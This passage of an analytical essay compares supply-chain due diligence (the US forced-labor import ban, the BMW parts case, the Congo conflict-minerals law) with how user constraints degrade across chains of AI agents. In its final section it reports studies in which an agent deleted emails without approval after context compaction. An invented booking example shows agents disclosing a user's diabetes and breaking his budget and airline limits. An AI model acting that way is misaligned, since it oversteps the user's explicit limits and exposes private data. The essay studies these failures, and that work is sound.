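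These totals are easy to confuse with older ones. Thompson Hine's *UFLPA Annual Strategy Update* (2025) reports more than 16,700 shipments detained and over 10,000 denied, but those figures use the old count and go back to June 2022. Those shipments were worth about $3.7 billion, over twelve times as much. For 2025 alone, Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports about 7,300 stopped shipments in the fiscal year, using the old count, while The Wire China's *Has Trump Shelved the Uyghur Forced Labor Law* (2026) reports more than 39,000 in the calendar year. Shipment counts from different versions of the dashboard are therefore of little use for comparing years.

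The reported dollar values agree more closely, and all show a fall of roughly 90 percent from 2024 to 2025. Groom (2026), writing for Reuters, gives $1.78 billion for 2024 and $187.7 million for 2025. The Wire China gives $1.4 billion and $178 million, and the *Wall Street Journal* figures cited in JD Supra's *UFLPA Enforcement* are $1.40 billion and $183 million. Some of these differences probably come from mixing fiscal and calendar years.

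### Why the value fell

The value of goods stopped fell by almost $1.6 billion between fiscal 2024 and 2025, and most of that drop must have come from solar panels and other semiconductor devices. Since 2022, they have accounted for $3.26 billion of the $3.94 billion in goods that CBP has stopped, according to Groom, which leaves only about $680 million for everything else. CBP detained about as many shipments in fiscal 2025 as in 2024, but the average shipment was worth less than a tenth as much.

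CBP may have stopped fewer panels because the import rules are working. Michael Littenberg, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told The Wire China that companies may be importing fewer goods made with Uyghur forced labor and that large companies have become better at complying.

Under the old count, CBP stopped an average of 1,062 shipments a month from November 2024 to March 2025 and 224 a month from April to August. Critics blame the government for the drop. In a letter to the Department of Homeland Security and CBP, DeLauro and Krishnamoorthi (2025) and 11 other House Democrats suggest that CBP moved staff to work on President Trump's new tariffs. Laura Murphy, who led research for the Entity List under President Biden, suspected that the administration was holding back before a summit with China.

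The timing supports the critics, because stops fell to just over 100 a month in April and May 2025, when the tariffs began, and importers don't clean up their supply chains that suddenly. But the letter compares those months with a winter when companies were rushing goods into the country ahead of the tariffs. CBP stopped a record 1,945 shipments in January 2025, according to The American Prospect (2025). The later figure of 224 a month is about 40 percent below the 2024 average of 383. CBP replied to the criticism by citing an average of 565 a month for fiscal 2025 to date, which is accurate but includes the winter rush.

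Enforcement has since picked up in some respects. The government added no company to the Entity List between January 2025 and July 2026, then added 43 at once and three more in October. But eight members of Congress from both parties wrote in a September letter that hundreds of proposed listings were still waiting for approval (Office of Rep. Chris Smith, 2026).

Detention figures alone cannot settle the argument, because they fall when fewer banned goods arrive and also when fewer officers look for them. CBP could tell which is happening by testing a random sample of imported cotton clothing every year. The share of the sample containing Xinjiang cotton would not depend on how many suspicious shipments officers stopped.

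### What a denial proves

When CBP denies entry, the importer has failed to meet the law's requirements in time. The goods may have involved forced labor, or a supplier three tiers away may have refused to hand over its invoices. Some importers may not try to gather the records. If collecting and translating them costs $20,000 and the shipment is worth $15,000, an importer will give up the shipment even if no forced labor was involved, unless it expects to need the same records again.

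This may help explain why small shipments are released so much less often than large ones. In fiscal 2025 CBP released only about 6.5 percent of the shipments it had stopped, by Troutman Pepper Locke's old-count figures. But since 2022 it has released more than 79 percent, by value, of stopped solar and other semiconductor goods. A solar company with tens of millions of dollars in goods held at the port can afford lawyers and a tracing department.

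A release also does not prove that conditions were good. CBP may have accepted that the act did not apply, or the importer may have overturned the presumption, and the dashboard does not distinguish between the two. The first kind of release shows only that the goods had no link to Xinjiang or a listed company. Importers may still be able to sell denied goods, since they can usually export them to another country.

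### A warning that reached the carmakers

The best-documented case under the act involves a small part for car electronics. Sichuan Jingweida Technology Group (JWD) made network transformers for Bourns, a California company. Bourns sold them to Lear, which built them into components for Volkswagen, BMW and Jaguar Land Rover. This made JWD a tier-3 supplier to all three carmakers. The dates come from the Senate Finance Committee.

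| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 8, 2023 | The US government announces that it will list JWD, and BMW learns of the decision |
| December 9 | JWD tells Bourns |
| December 11 | The listing takes effect, and Bourns stops all shipments of JWD's products |
| January 3, 2024 | Bourns tells Lear that JWD made its transformers |
| January 11 | Lear writes to the carmakers |
| Later in January | Volkswagen reports affected cars to CBP |
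| April 5 | BMW begins to stop its imports, by its own account |
| April 9 | The committee asks BMW whether it ever bought from JWD, directly or indirectly |
| April 10 | BMW answers that JWD is not on its supplier list |
| April 25 | BMW confirms that one of its suppliers bought from JWD |
| May 6 | BMW tells the committee about the imported cars |

Volkswagen's cars were already on their way to the United States when Lear's letter arrived. Volkswagen told CBP and replaced the part at the ports before the cars entered the market. BMW received the same information on the same day and kept importing. Between the listing and April it imported at least 8,000 Minis with the part, as well as spare parts. The committee does not say how many of these arrived before BMW received the letter.

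BMW maintains that its April 10 answer was accurate because JWD was not a tier-1 supplier, but the committee had also asked about indirect purchases. By BMW's own account, it had begun stopping imports of JWD's parts on April 5, five days before it gave that answer. Although April 5 was before the committee questioned BMW, the committee believes that BMW stopped only because of its inquiries, which also went to Lear. In a follow-up letter in June, committee chairman Wyden (2024) asked BMW what it had done on receiving the January warning and whether any outsider had prompted the April decision. The carmakers said publicly that they had acted to bring their cars into compliance, according to CBS News' *BMW, Jaguar Land Rover, VW used parts made with Chinese forced labor*.

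Jaguar Land Rover's more specific explanation is that the parent company team that received Lear's letter did not pass it to the US sales subsidiary, the legal importer. The subsidiary kept importing spare parts until Lear contacted it directly on April 22.

The warning reached the carmakers 31 days after the listing. Bourns took 23 of those days to tell Lear, a delay it attributes mainly to holiday shutdowns. BMW then took another 85 days to begin stopping imports, so almost three-quarters of the total delay came after it had received the warning. Volkswagen faced the same law and had the same supplier at the same distance, so neither a weak law nor a distant supplier explains this part of the failure. A chain of AI agents could fail as BMW did if an agent receives a notice to stop using a sub-agent but nothing connects that notice to the part of the system that assigns the work.

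Before the listing, the problem looks more like one of distance along the supply chain. Australian researchers named JWD in a 2020 report on labor transfers, and researchers at Sheffield Hallam University named it again in 2022. Volkswagen looked into the allegations both times and concluded that it had no connection to JWD. Yet Lear had a 2013 approval document on its own letterhead that named JWD as the manufacturer, and its staff had audited JWD's factory in 2014. Bourns dealt only with Lear and had no contact with any carmaker. The information Volkswagen needed was one tier away, in the files of Lear, which had apparently never connected them to Volkswagen's searches.

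### Questionnaires and audits in China

The carmakers had relied mainly on questionnaires, which suppliers pass from tier to tier like the conflict-minerals survey, sometimes through twelve tiers or more. The carmakers then checked the names they received against the Entity List and press reports. A supplier that answers falsely or not at all can hide every supplier further up the chain.

The answers about JWD were all reassuring. JWD told Bourns in January 2022 that it did not use forced labor or source from Xinjiang. Lear assessed Bourns in October 2023 and found no concerns, and Bourns confirmed in November that its goods were free of forced labor. Less than a month later, the US government announced JWD's listing.

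Audits also failed to settle whether JWD used forced labor. Bourns had audited JWD's site eleven times since 2012 and had its own employee there from 2014. An audit in July 2023 found no concerns about forced labor, and neither did one that Bourns carried out after the listing. The auditors may have missed forced labor, or JWD may have stopped using transferred workers by then. The most specific allegation, about 200 workers, concerned 2018, although the Sheffield Hallam researchers reported that JWD was still taking part in labor transfers in 2020. The listing created a legal presumption but did not determine which explanation was correct.

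The committee's other evidence makes it hard to trust clean audits. With very few exceptions, the companies it questioned said their on-site audits had never found any sign of forced labor and their hotlines had never received a credible report of it. Chinese rules required them to schedule audits of direct suppliers in advance, which gives factories time to prepare. A US labor official told Congress that audits in Xinjiang must take place under government oversight, so workers cannot speak without fear of reprisal, and that the authorities had reportedly detained or threatened auditors.

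Audits also rarely went beyond tier 1. Volkswagen had more than 3,000 direct suppliers in China and possibly tens of thousands of indirect ones. Over three years it carried out 211 sustainability audits of direct suppliers and two of indirect suppliers. It also conducted 56 audits to trace battery materials. Volkswagen could not have learned much about suppliers like JWD from two sustainability audits.

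The listing achieved more in three days than the audits had in eleven years. Once the government announced it, JWD itself told its customer, and Bourns stopped the shipments at once because it knew its own customers could no longer sell the part in the United States. The strongest argument for a border ban is that a public list gives every company in the chain the same warning and a commercial reason to pass it on, even if some do so slowly.

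But the list depends on the research behind it, and more than three years passed between the Australian report and JWD's listing. Researchers often find such companies because they publicly announce that they take part in "poverty alleviation", an official term for labor transfers. According to the committee, fewer companies now announce this, so the lists are becoming less complete. A supplier can avoid attention by disclosing less about its workers, without changing how it treats them.

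### Third countries and clean production lines

Companies can also avoid the ban by sending materials through other countries. For example, a Chinese mill might sell yarn to a factory in Vietnam, which makes a shirt and exports it as Vietnamese. The law covers the shirt if it contains any Xinjiang cotton, but a customs officer would have to suspect that a Vietnamese product contains Chinese materials. The members of Congress who wrote in September 2026 warned that this risk is growing because Xinjiang's textile industry is expanding and depends on exports.

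CBP can look beyond the country that exported a product. Most of the solar goods it stopped came from Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand, according to Groom. Assembly outside China therefore does not guarantee entry, though this does not show how many similar shipments got through. Solar panels were an obvious target because polysilicon, their raw material, was a priority under the act from the start, while a few grams of cotton in a toy are much easier to overlook.

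A separate production line for the US market is harder to deal with because it can be legal. Suppose a manufacturer makes 100 batches of solar panels a year, 60 with polysilicon from Xinjiang and 40 with polysilicon from elsewhere. American customers buy 30 batches. Before the law, about 18 of these would have contained Xinjiang material. After it, the manufacturer reserves 30 of the 40 batches made without Xinjiang polysilicon for the United States and sells the other 70 batches in countries that do not check where the polysilicon came from. Its American customers receive panels with no Xinjiang material and accurate documents, but the manufacturer still buys as much polysilicon from Xinjiang as before.

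CBP's figures cannot show how common this is. Manufacturers with a well-documented clean line could account for the high share of solar goods that CBP eventually released, but so could manufacturers that had left Xinjiang altogether. Telling them apart would require knowing what the same factories sold to other markets, and US importers need records only for the goods they bring in.

A clean line helps a manufacturer much less once the whole company is listed, because the presumption then applies to everything it makes. The manufacturer has to change its purchasing for all markets or lose its American sales. It may also try to sell through a company with a different name, as a suspended Rwandan coltan exporter appears to have done. Foley & Lardner therefore advise importers to check for aliases and affiliated firms.

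Bans in other markets would help too. If European customers in the example also buy 30 batches and refuse Xinjiang material, the manufacturer needs 60 clean batches and has only 40. It has to replace the material in 20 more, which cuts its purchases from Xinjiang by a third. The EU ban could have this effect from December 2027 if the authorities can prove enough cases for manufacturers to take it seriously.

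Indonesia, Cambodia, Pakistan and several other countries have also adopted import bans, according to Steptoe, after the United States, in a trade investigation, criticized 60 trading partners for not having or enforcing them. A ban in a country that processes Chinese materials could stop Xinjiang cotton before it becomes a shirt. But these countries adopted their bans under American pressure, and a government whose factories depend on cheap Chinese yarn has little reason to check it for Xinjiang cotton.

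## Judging whether conditions changed at the far end of the chain

If a solar manufacturer keeps a separate production line for the United States, the importer can carry out its checks properly and receive panels made without forced labor, even though no worker in Xinjiang is better off.

Three questions are easily confused: whether the buyer followed the procedure, whether its product is free of the forbidden input, and whether people at the far end of the chain live better. An evaluator can answer the first from the buyer's own files. The second requires production records or tests on the goods. The third requires years of data from around the mines or factories and an estimate of what would have happened without the law.

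Officials usually check only the first two. Section 1502 is an exception, because Congress also ordered GAO to assess whether the rule promoted peace and security in the DRC and its neighbors. GAO's 2024 report was the last one the law required.

### Clean phones and poorer miners

Suppose ten small tantalum mines employ 100 diggers each, who earn $100 a month. An armed group controls three of the mines and takes a tenth of the diggers' earnings there, or $3,000 a month. The phone brands can't tell which three, so they all switch to ore from Australia. Every brand has followed the required steps and can truthfully report that its phones contain no ore from a mine the group controls.

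The ten mines now sell to a trader whom no disclosure law covers and who pays 40 percent less, so each digger earns $60 a month. To keep its $3,000, the armed group raises its share to a sixth, which leaves diggers at its three mines with $50 a month instead of $90. The 700 diggers at the other seven mines, which never paid the group, have lost 40 percent of their income. The brands have succeeded on procedure and product, but all 1,000 diggers are poorer and the armed group has lost nothing.

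If no other trader had stepped in, the group would have lost its $3,000 but kept its weapons, and it could have started robbing villages or fighting for a gold mine.

### How buyers left eastern Congo

Much of this happened after Congress passed section 1502 in July 2010. Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt explain in *More legislation, more violence?* (2018) that many companies found it easier to stop buying from the region than to document a whole supply chain or risk bad publicity. The DRC supplied about 15 percent of the world's tantalum ore and very little of its tin, tungsten or gold, so companies lost little by leaving.

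In 2011 two coalitions of electronics companies, whose members included Apple, Dell, Microsoft and Nokia, stopped buying from smelters that could not prove their ore did not fund conflict. The Malaysia Smelting Corporation, which had bought up to 80 percent of eastern Congo's tin, then stopped buying there. Chinese buyers kept buying, but at a very large discount.

Official exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten fell sharply between 2010 and 2012. Smuggling may account for part of the drop. But satellite images show that deforestation slowed around mines for these metals and not around gold mines, which suggests that people were digging less.

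From September 2010 to March 2011, Congolese President Joseph Kabila banned artisanal mining, which is done mostly by hand, in the provinces of North Kivu, South Kivu and Maniema. Because his ban began less than two months after the US law, researchers struggle to separate the effects of the two.

### What GAO found about violence

For the period from July 2004 to December 2022, GAO compared the territories in eastern Congo that the law probably affected most with those it probably affected less. The more affected group consists of the three provinces under Kabila's ban and five other territories with mines in the conflict zones marked on a 2011 US government map.

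The method compares changes. If the share of months with violence rose from 10 to 25 percent in the more affected territories and from 5 to 10 percent in the others, it would link 10 points of the rise to the law. In simplified form, GAO's main model is

V = a + m + b₁L + b₂LG + b₃LT + controls

V is the chance of at least one violent event in a territory in a given month, a is the territory's usual level, and m is whatever changed everywhere that month, such as an approaching election. L is 1 in the more affected territories after the law passed and 0 otherwise. G is the number of artisanal gold mines in the territory, and T is the number of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines there. The controls include mineral prices, rainfall and recent violence nearby.

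If the law had reduced violence, at least one of the three b values should be clearly negative, but none was. The general effect, b₁, was positive but not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and b₃ was close to zero. The gold effect, b₂, was clearly positive, at roughly 0.13 percentage points per mine. Before the law, the more affected territories with gold mines saw violence in 14.3 percent of months. They had about 75 gold mines on average, so the gold effect adds almost 10 percentage points. That is an increase of 69 percent, with GAO's margin of error running from 43 to 95 percent, and the chance of a battle roughly doubled.

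One version of the analysis did show less violence in the territories with the fewest and the most tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, but not in the territories in between. That pattern has no obvious explanation, so it is weak evidence of a benefit.

GAO describes the result as a spread of violence. The model counts a month with one attack the same as a month with twenty, so it shows that violence reached more places more often but doesn't measure the total amount. GAO's estimates for the number of violent events were less stable. A separate GAO comparison of eight neighboring countries with similar countries elsewhere showed no likely effect.

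Gold is easier to smuggle than other minerals, so it is an obvious alternative for armed groups when those minerals lose their buyers. Most Congolese gold goes to jewelry markets in the Middle East and Asia, which the SEC rule does not cover.

### The SEC's objections

The SEC rejected much of this analysis in a letter that GAO printed with its report. It objected to counting the rule's effects from July 2010, since companies filed no disclosures until 2014. GAO replied that companies and governments reacted as soon as the law passed. GAO's start date is right for judging whether the policy as a whole worked, because buyers did leave years before the first filing. But its estimate is weak evidence about the effect of the disclosures themselves.

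The SEC also pointed out that the law covered all of eastern Congo, so there is no territory without the law to use as a comparison. Without it, violence in the mining areas might have risen even more. The law might also have reduced violence in the less affected territories, and GAO's method would then count the wider gap as an increase in violence in the more affected ones. GAO expects the opposite error, since fighters and miners who moved away would have carried violence into the less affected territories and narrowed the gap. It isn't possible to tell from the data which of these happened.

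Other events may have driven the violence too. The SEC pointed to the first rebellion by M23, the armed group that later seized the Rubaya mines. That rebellion took place around the city of Goma in 2012 and 2013. GAO replied that the gold result holds when the data stop at the end of 2016, but that period still includes the rebellion. A better answer is that, according to GAO's list of territories, Goma and the surrounding territory of Nyiragongo had no artisanal gold mines. Fighting there would therefore raise violence in affected places without gold and make the gold effect look smaller.

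The records of violence come from ACLED, an organization that collects reports from the media, local monitors and other groups. The SEC's last objection was that if the law drew attention to mining areas, ACLED may have recorded more of the violence that was already going on there. GAO cited a study that compared ACLED's records with villagers' memories. The two matched closely for 2008 and 2009, but ACLED missed more of the violence in 2010 and 2011. By 2018, a local tracker launched the year before was the only source for 38 percent of the recorded events. When GAO removed the events known only from that tracker, the gold effect barely changed.

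After this exchange, GAO softened its causal claims to an association. Four of the analysts who worked on the report later wrote under their own names, in *The Dodd-Frank Act’s Persistent Effect on Violence* (Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues, 2026), that the act contributed to the spread of conflict. They use the same data and essentially the same model as GAO, so their paper adds explanation but no independent confirmation.

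### Why the studies disagree

Parker and Vadheim's *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (2017) developed the model that GAO adapted. Their explanation uses the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "stationary bandit". An armed group that expects to hold a mine for years has reason to keep rivals away and let the miners work, because its income depends on their output. When buyers leave, the mine is worth less, and the group may gain more by looting villages or attacking a gold mine. Using data up to 2012, they estimated that looting of civilians more than doubled and that battles shifted towards gold areas.

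The list of 659 mines they used may have favored sites that researchers could reach easily. Stoop and colleagues repeated the analysis with 2,282 mines and again found more looting, battles and violence against civilians. They then extended the data to 2015 to see whether conditions had improved after the early harm. By then the increase was concentrated in gold areas. In an affected territory with the average number of gold mines, looting was 51 percent more likely than before the law, battles 44 percent and violence against civilians 28 percent.

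Baik, Even-Tov, Han and Park (2024) report a much more favorable result in *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation*. According to the SEC's letter, they found that conflicts in the mining regions of the DRC and its neighbors fell by about 35 percent relative to other regions once companies had to report. The SEC criticized GAO for omitting this figure.

| Study | Data | Effect counted from | Near gold mines | Near tin, tantalum and tungsten mines |
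|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim | 2004–2012 | 2010 | More battles | Battles moved away |
| Stoop and colleagues | 2004–2015 | 2010 | More battles and looting | No clear increase |
| GAO | 2004–2022 | 2010 | More frequent violence | No clear effect |
| Baik and colleagues | 2010–2019 | 2014 | More likely conflict | Less likely conflict |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline years. Suppose a region had 10 violent events a month before 2010, 20 a month from 2010 to 2013, and 13 a month after that. Violence in the last period is 35 percent lower than in 2010 to 2013, but 30 percent higher than in the years before the law. Only the second comparison includes the harm that may have followed when buyers left. Baik and colleagues have no data from before 2010, so they can't make that comparison. Their data from before 2014 also include M23's first rebellion, and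 part of the later fall may reflect its defeat in 2013.

The studies also cover different areas. The other three compare territories within eastern Congo, while the 35 percent figure combines the DRC with neighboring countries. GAO set that figure aside partly because nobody can tell how much of the fall took place in the DRC. Rockmore and colleagues add that the new tracker probably inflated recorded violence from 2017. But more complete records would make a fall harder to find, so this criticism does little to explain the favorable result.

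None of the three studies that start in 2010 cleanly separates the effects of the US law from those of Kabila's ban. In the data Stoop and colleagues used, the ban covered 22 of the 27 affected territories. GAO treats the ban as a response to the US law and therefore as part of its effect, but some scholars believe the government wanted to clear informal miners from land it had promised to industrial companies, and the SEC cites observers who thought a mass rape near a tin mine had prompted the ban. The ban lasted only six months, so it can't easily explain violence in 2015 on its own, but it may well have caused much of the early damage.

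All four studies found the same result for gold, so that finding is the most reliable. For tin, tantalum and tungsten, the longer studies' results range from no clear effect to an improvement after 2014. The law may have helped somewhat around those mines after the initial shock, but not enough to show up in GAO's comparison with the years before 2010.

### Jobs, health and armed groups' income

Living conditions depend on income as well as safety from violence. Bloem (2023), whose work GAO cites, estimated that the law reduced the number of workers at tin, tantalum and tungsten mines by 42 to 51 percent. Up to 16 percent of the DRC's population depends on artisanal mining. Researchers generally agree that the slowdown immediately made mining communities poorer, and according to Stoop and colleagues, even the law's supporters accept this as a necessary harm in weakening armed groups. The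 slowdown may also have helped those groups recruit, since unemployed miners have less to lose by joining.

In *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights*, Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016) studied children born before 2013. Their most conservative estimate is that deaths before the first birthday rose from 60 to 146 per 1,000 births in villages that the law and the mining ban targeted (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Conflict Minerals and Unexpected Tradeoffs*, 2018). They also found some evidence that mothers were using less health care for their babies, which would fit a sudden loss of income.

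That is 86 additional deaths per 1,000 births, a very large effect for a disclosure rule. The estimate covers years when Kabila's ban and the buyers' departure affected the same villages, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the US law. It also doesn't show whether infant mortality fell again after trade resumed.

Some evidence is more favorable. The US State Department reported in 2017 that tracing schemes had reduced armed groups' presence around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, though conflict around gold mines had not decreased. The International Peace Information Service, a Belgian institute, visited 829 mines in eastern Congo between 2021 and 2023 and found that armed groups, army units or criminal networks interfered at 55 percent of the gold mines and 35 percent of the others. One survey can't show a trend, but we would expect this gap if tracing had helped. Congolese officials also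 told the US development agency that the law had reduced illegal taxes and raised government revenue.

An armed group that loses income from a mine does not necessarily become weaker, because it may have other sources of money. UN experts found that M23 earned an average of $27,000 a month in 2022 by taxing people who carried goods through a single border crossing. Other groups sell charcoal, timber or cannabis, or kidnap people for ransom. Experts told GAO that minerals help to sustain the fighting but are not its main cause, and that they would not expect a disclosure rule to reduce violence much by itself. The level of violence is therefore a very hard test for the law, but reducing violence was the purpose Congress gave it. The harm to miners' incomes counts against the law in any case.

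The later years will be harder to judge. The local tracker went offline in 2023, so ACLED's newer figures for the DRC are not comparable with the old ones, and researchers can't simply extend GAO's analysis to the period after M23 took Rubaya.

### What outsiders can learn about Xinjiang

Much less is known about what the US import ban has done for workers in Xinjiang. CBP can count the goods it stops, but that doesn't show how many people no longer have to pick cotton. The region's textile industry has reportedly grown, which suggests that the ban has not deprived it of customers, but a growing industry could in principle employ more willing workers and fewer forced ones.

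A study like those on Congo would need records of forced labor from before and after the ban, in places the ban affected to different degrees. For Congo, researchers can combine news reports, local monitors, mine visits and household surveys. Each source is incomplete, but one can expose gaps in another, as when the villagers' memories exposed gaps in ACLED's records. In Xinjiang, where workers can't speak freely, a survey that found no complaints could mean either that conditions had improved or that people were afraid to answer.

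Satellite images could show that a factory had closed or a cotton field lay empty, much as they showed less deforestation around Congolese mines, but they couldn't show whether the workers had come by choice. If a factory lost its American orders, its workers might go home, or the authorities might send them to another factory that sells within China. A fall in public announcements of labor transfers could mean either fewer transfers or more secrecy.

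The lack of evidence means that claims of the ban's success rest on the first two levels, the importers' procedures and the goods that reach American shops, but it doesn't show that the ban failed.

### When leaving is the right choice

A company that stops buying from a region can satisfy the wording of a constraint but miss its purpose. The assistant in the earlier example could likewise keep the woman's medical data private by never booking her treatment, but she would notice at once and change her instructions. A phone brand gets no such correction from this process when it has made things worse, because its customers never meet the digger who lost his income and its report shows only that its tantalum now comes from Australia.

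Leaving can still be right, especially where nobody can check conditions. A buyer that stays can do good only if it can find abuses and press for changes. In Xinjiang it has little chance of doing either, and its money still supports factories that may use forced labor. If buyers stayed no matter how little they could see, a government would also lose nothing by keeping inspectors out.

There is also a moral reason to avoid goods made with forced labor, whether or not doing so helps the workers. Most people think it wrong to buy stolen goods even if the thief will easily find another customer. A company may refuse to profit from forced labor on the same grounds, and its customers may want it to. For such buyers, a product made without forced labor is a goal in itself, though they shouldn't then claim to have helped the workers.

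These arguments were weaker for Congo in 2010. Researchers were already visiting hundreds of mines there, and many had no armed group, so buyers could have learned more before they left. Their departure hurt miners at sites with and without armed groups. The argument about incentives also failed, because a digger at a peaceful mine could not make an armed group leave another one and could not prove to a phone company that his ore was clean. Tagging schemes later gave miners a way to prove this, although the smuggling from Rubaya showed how easily traders could abuse them.

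A buyer that leaves should state what evidence would bring it back, and honest suppliers must be able to produce that evidence. To apply the EU directive's test of whether suspension would do more harm than the abuse, the buyer needs to know something about the people at the far end of the chain, and that information is hardest to get where the case for leaving is strongest.

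## How a user's constraint travels down a chain of AI agents

A phone brand has to learn about a distant mine from people who may be afraid to answer. A user of AI agents starts in a better position, because the first agent receives the constraint exactly as the user wrote it. But every agent that passes the task on rewrites the constraint, and its meaning can be lost or changed each time.

### What one agent tells the next

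The agents in these chains run on language models, which can take only a limited amount of text into account at one time, called the context. An assistant's context holds the user's request, the files it has opened and the results of its searches. To delegate, the assistant divides the task into parts and writes each sub-agent a message, called a handoff. The sub-agent starts with a new context containing its own standing instructions, a list of the tools it may use, and the handoff.

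*Governance at the Boundary* (Li and Wang, 2026) uses chains like this to test how agents check bank customers. If a handoff omits a constraint, later agents can't recover it. They can't even tell it is missing, because the handoff looks the same as one for a task that never had a constraint.

The assistant could forward the user's own words with every handoff, but a long history costs money to process and can distract the sub-agent from its part of the task. Forwarding can also violate the user's constraint, as it would if the assistant passed "Don't tell the hotel that I have diabetes" on to the hotel's agent.

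An agent can also lose a constraint before it delegates anything. When a session grows too long for the context window, software replaces its earlier part with a summary, which developers call compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the constraint. When the next message repeated the constraint, the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 sessions, so the missing constraint was not the only cause.

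In the larger set of tests, compaction kept only 17 percent of such constraints on average. GPT-5.4-mini kept the most, but its rate ranged from 6.7 to 98 percent depending on the kind of session. The summaries focus on the goal, the state of the work and the next steps, so they can easily leave out an instruction like "don't act until I tell you." An agent that delegates late in a long session may therefore have no constraint left to pass on.

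### When the next agent belongs to another company

Within one company, the same developers can write the standing instructions for every agent and keep a single log of what the agents did. If a sub-agent breaks a constraint, the developers can read the handoffs in order and find the one that left it out.

When a user's assistant passes a task to another company's agent, that agent comes with its own company's instructions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) warns that sub-agents may have hidden prompts, separate memories and their own credentials. A travel company could instruct its booking agent to favor partner hotels or to fill in every field of a form. Either instruction may conflict with what the user wants, and the user's assistant can't read it.

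*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes an agent's owner, who keeps it running and can shut it down, from its principal and from its delegator, who gave it the task. For the last agent in a long chain, the owner may be a company the user has never heard of, and the delegator may be another agent. The user is still the principal but can neither instruct the agent nor shut it down.

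The receiving company also has good reason to limit which instructions its agent obeys. Attackers hide instructions in messages and web pages to take control of agents, a technique called prompt injection. To guard against this, developers may make the agent give less weight to instructions from outside. The agent may then give little weight to a legitimate "do not store this" from another company's agent.

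Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each company in an AI supply chain typically sees and controls only the parts it manages. They expect agents to make these chains change more often, because an agent can choose a service while it works. Unlike the phone brand's suppliers, which existed before it placed its order, a chain of agents may form during the task and dissolve when the task is done, so nobody can audit it beforehand.

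### A trip with three constraints

In an invented example, a man asks his assistant to book a week in Lisbon for less than $2,000 in total. He tells it not to share his health data and not to book flights with Northline. The assistant knows from his files that he has diabetes and needs a fridge for his insulin.

The assistant first hands the task to a travel company's booking agent. It asks for a week in Lisbon for less than $2,000 in total, without Northline, and adds that the traveler is diabetic, needs a fridge in his room and would appreciate discretion. Mentioning the diabetes already breaks the constraint on health data, and it was unnecessary because the assistant could have asked for a fridge without giving a reason.

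The booking agent writes the second handoff to the agent of a wholesaler that combines flights and rooms. It asks for a package under $2,000, mentions the diabetes and the fridge, and says that the client would prefer not to fly with Northline. It leaves out the words "in total" and the request for discretion.

The wholesaler's agent books a room for $900. In the third handoff, it asks a ticket seller's agent for a return flight under $1,100 for a diabetic passenger, avoiding Northline if possible. The ticket seller's agent finds a $1,080 flight that is sold by another airline but operated by Northline.

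The fourth handoff goes to an agent that fills in the passenger form. The form has an optional field for medical conditions, so the agent enters "diabetes" and sends the form to the airline. The agent can see that Northline operates the flight, but nobody has told it that the passenger objects.

The room and the flight cost $1,980. The booking agent then adds $70 for travel insurance and a $45 fee, so the man pays $2,095. After the assistant's first message, every agent has more or less followed the instructions in its handoff. The man will see the price on his bill and the airline's name at the gate, if not before, but he may never find out that at least four companies now have a record of his diabetes.

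Each constraint could have fared better or worse, depending on how the agents worded it:

| Constraint | Kept | Weakened | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $2,000 in total | Each agent gets a share, and the assistant adds up all prices before paying | The limit covers the package but not the fees | "Find a good price" |
| No health data | "Room with a fridge" | "Diabetic, please be discreet" | "Diabetic, needs a fridge" |
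| No Northline | "No flight that Northline sells or operates" | "Prefers not to fly with Northline" | "Any airline" |

The three constraints need different treatment. The budget limits total spending, so no sub-agent can check it alone. The ban on Northline has to be passed to the agent that picks the flight, and its wording has to cover Northline flights sold under another name. The health data are safest if the first agent leaves them out of its handoff, because later agents then can't reveal them, even if they are never told about the constraint.

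### What survives one handoff

Experiments show the same uneven loss. For *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 scenarios from fields such as scheduling, human resources and medical administration. Each contained facts the next agent needed and limits on the use of sensitive information, such as "for the coordinator only". A language model then scored each limit in the handoffs as 1 if it survived word for word, 0.75 if it was paraphrased, 0.35 if it was weakened, and 0 if it was missing.

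Across ordinary handoff formats, the limits scored 0.95 on average for GPT-5-mini, 0.92 for Qwen3-32B and 0.88 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. With the handoff capped at 25 words, the scores fell to between 0.56 and 0.69, and between 25 and 39 percent of the limits disappeared completely. The facts still scored at least 0.97, so the models cut the limits long before they cut the facts. A cap of 25 words is severe, though, and at 40 words the limits scored between 0.71 and 0.92.

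The researchers relabeled the same text as instructions to test whether models drop a limit because they take it for background. The relabeling made no consistent difference, so marking a constraint as important is not a reliable way to get it through a short summary.

The wording matters a great deal once the limit has arrived. In another experiment, the next agent always received the sensitive fact, and the researchers varied only the strength of the limit that came with it. The table shows how many of 48 outputs revealed the fact:

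| Limit in the handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| "Please consider not disclosing" | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| A statement that the fact is confidential | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| "Do not disclose", naming the fact | 2 | 2 | 1 |

These counts miss some paraphrases, but counting those too does not remove the sharp drop after "use discretion". The assistant's remark that the traveler "would appreciate discretion" is about as vague as "use discretion", so it would probably have had little effect even if every agent had repeated it.

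A handoff that states the user's limit explicitly can also protect it better than leaving the task to one agent. When a single agent saw the whole conversation, including the full limit, GPT-5-mini revealed the fact in 20 of 48 outputs and DeepSeek-R1-32B in 11. With an explicit handoff, the counts fell to two and one.

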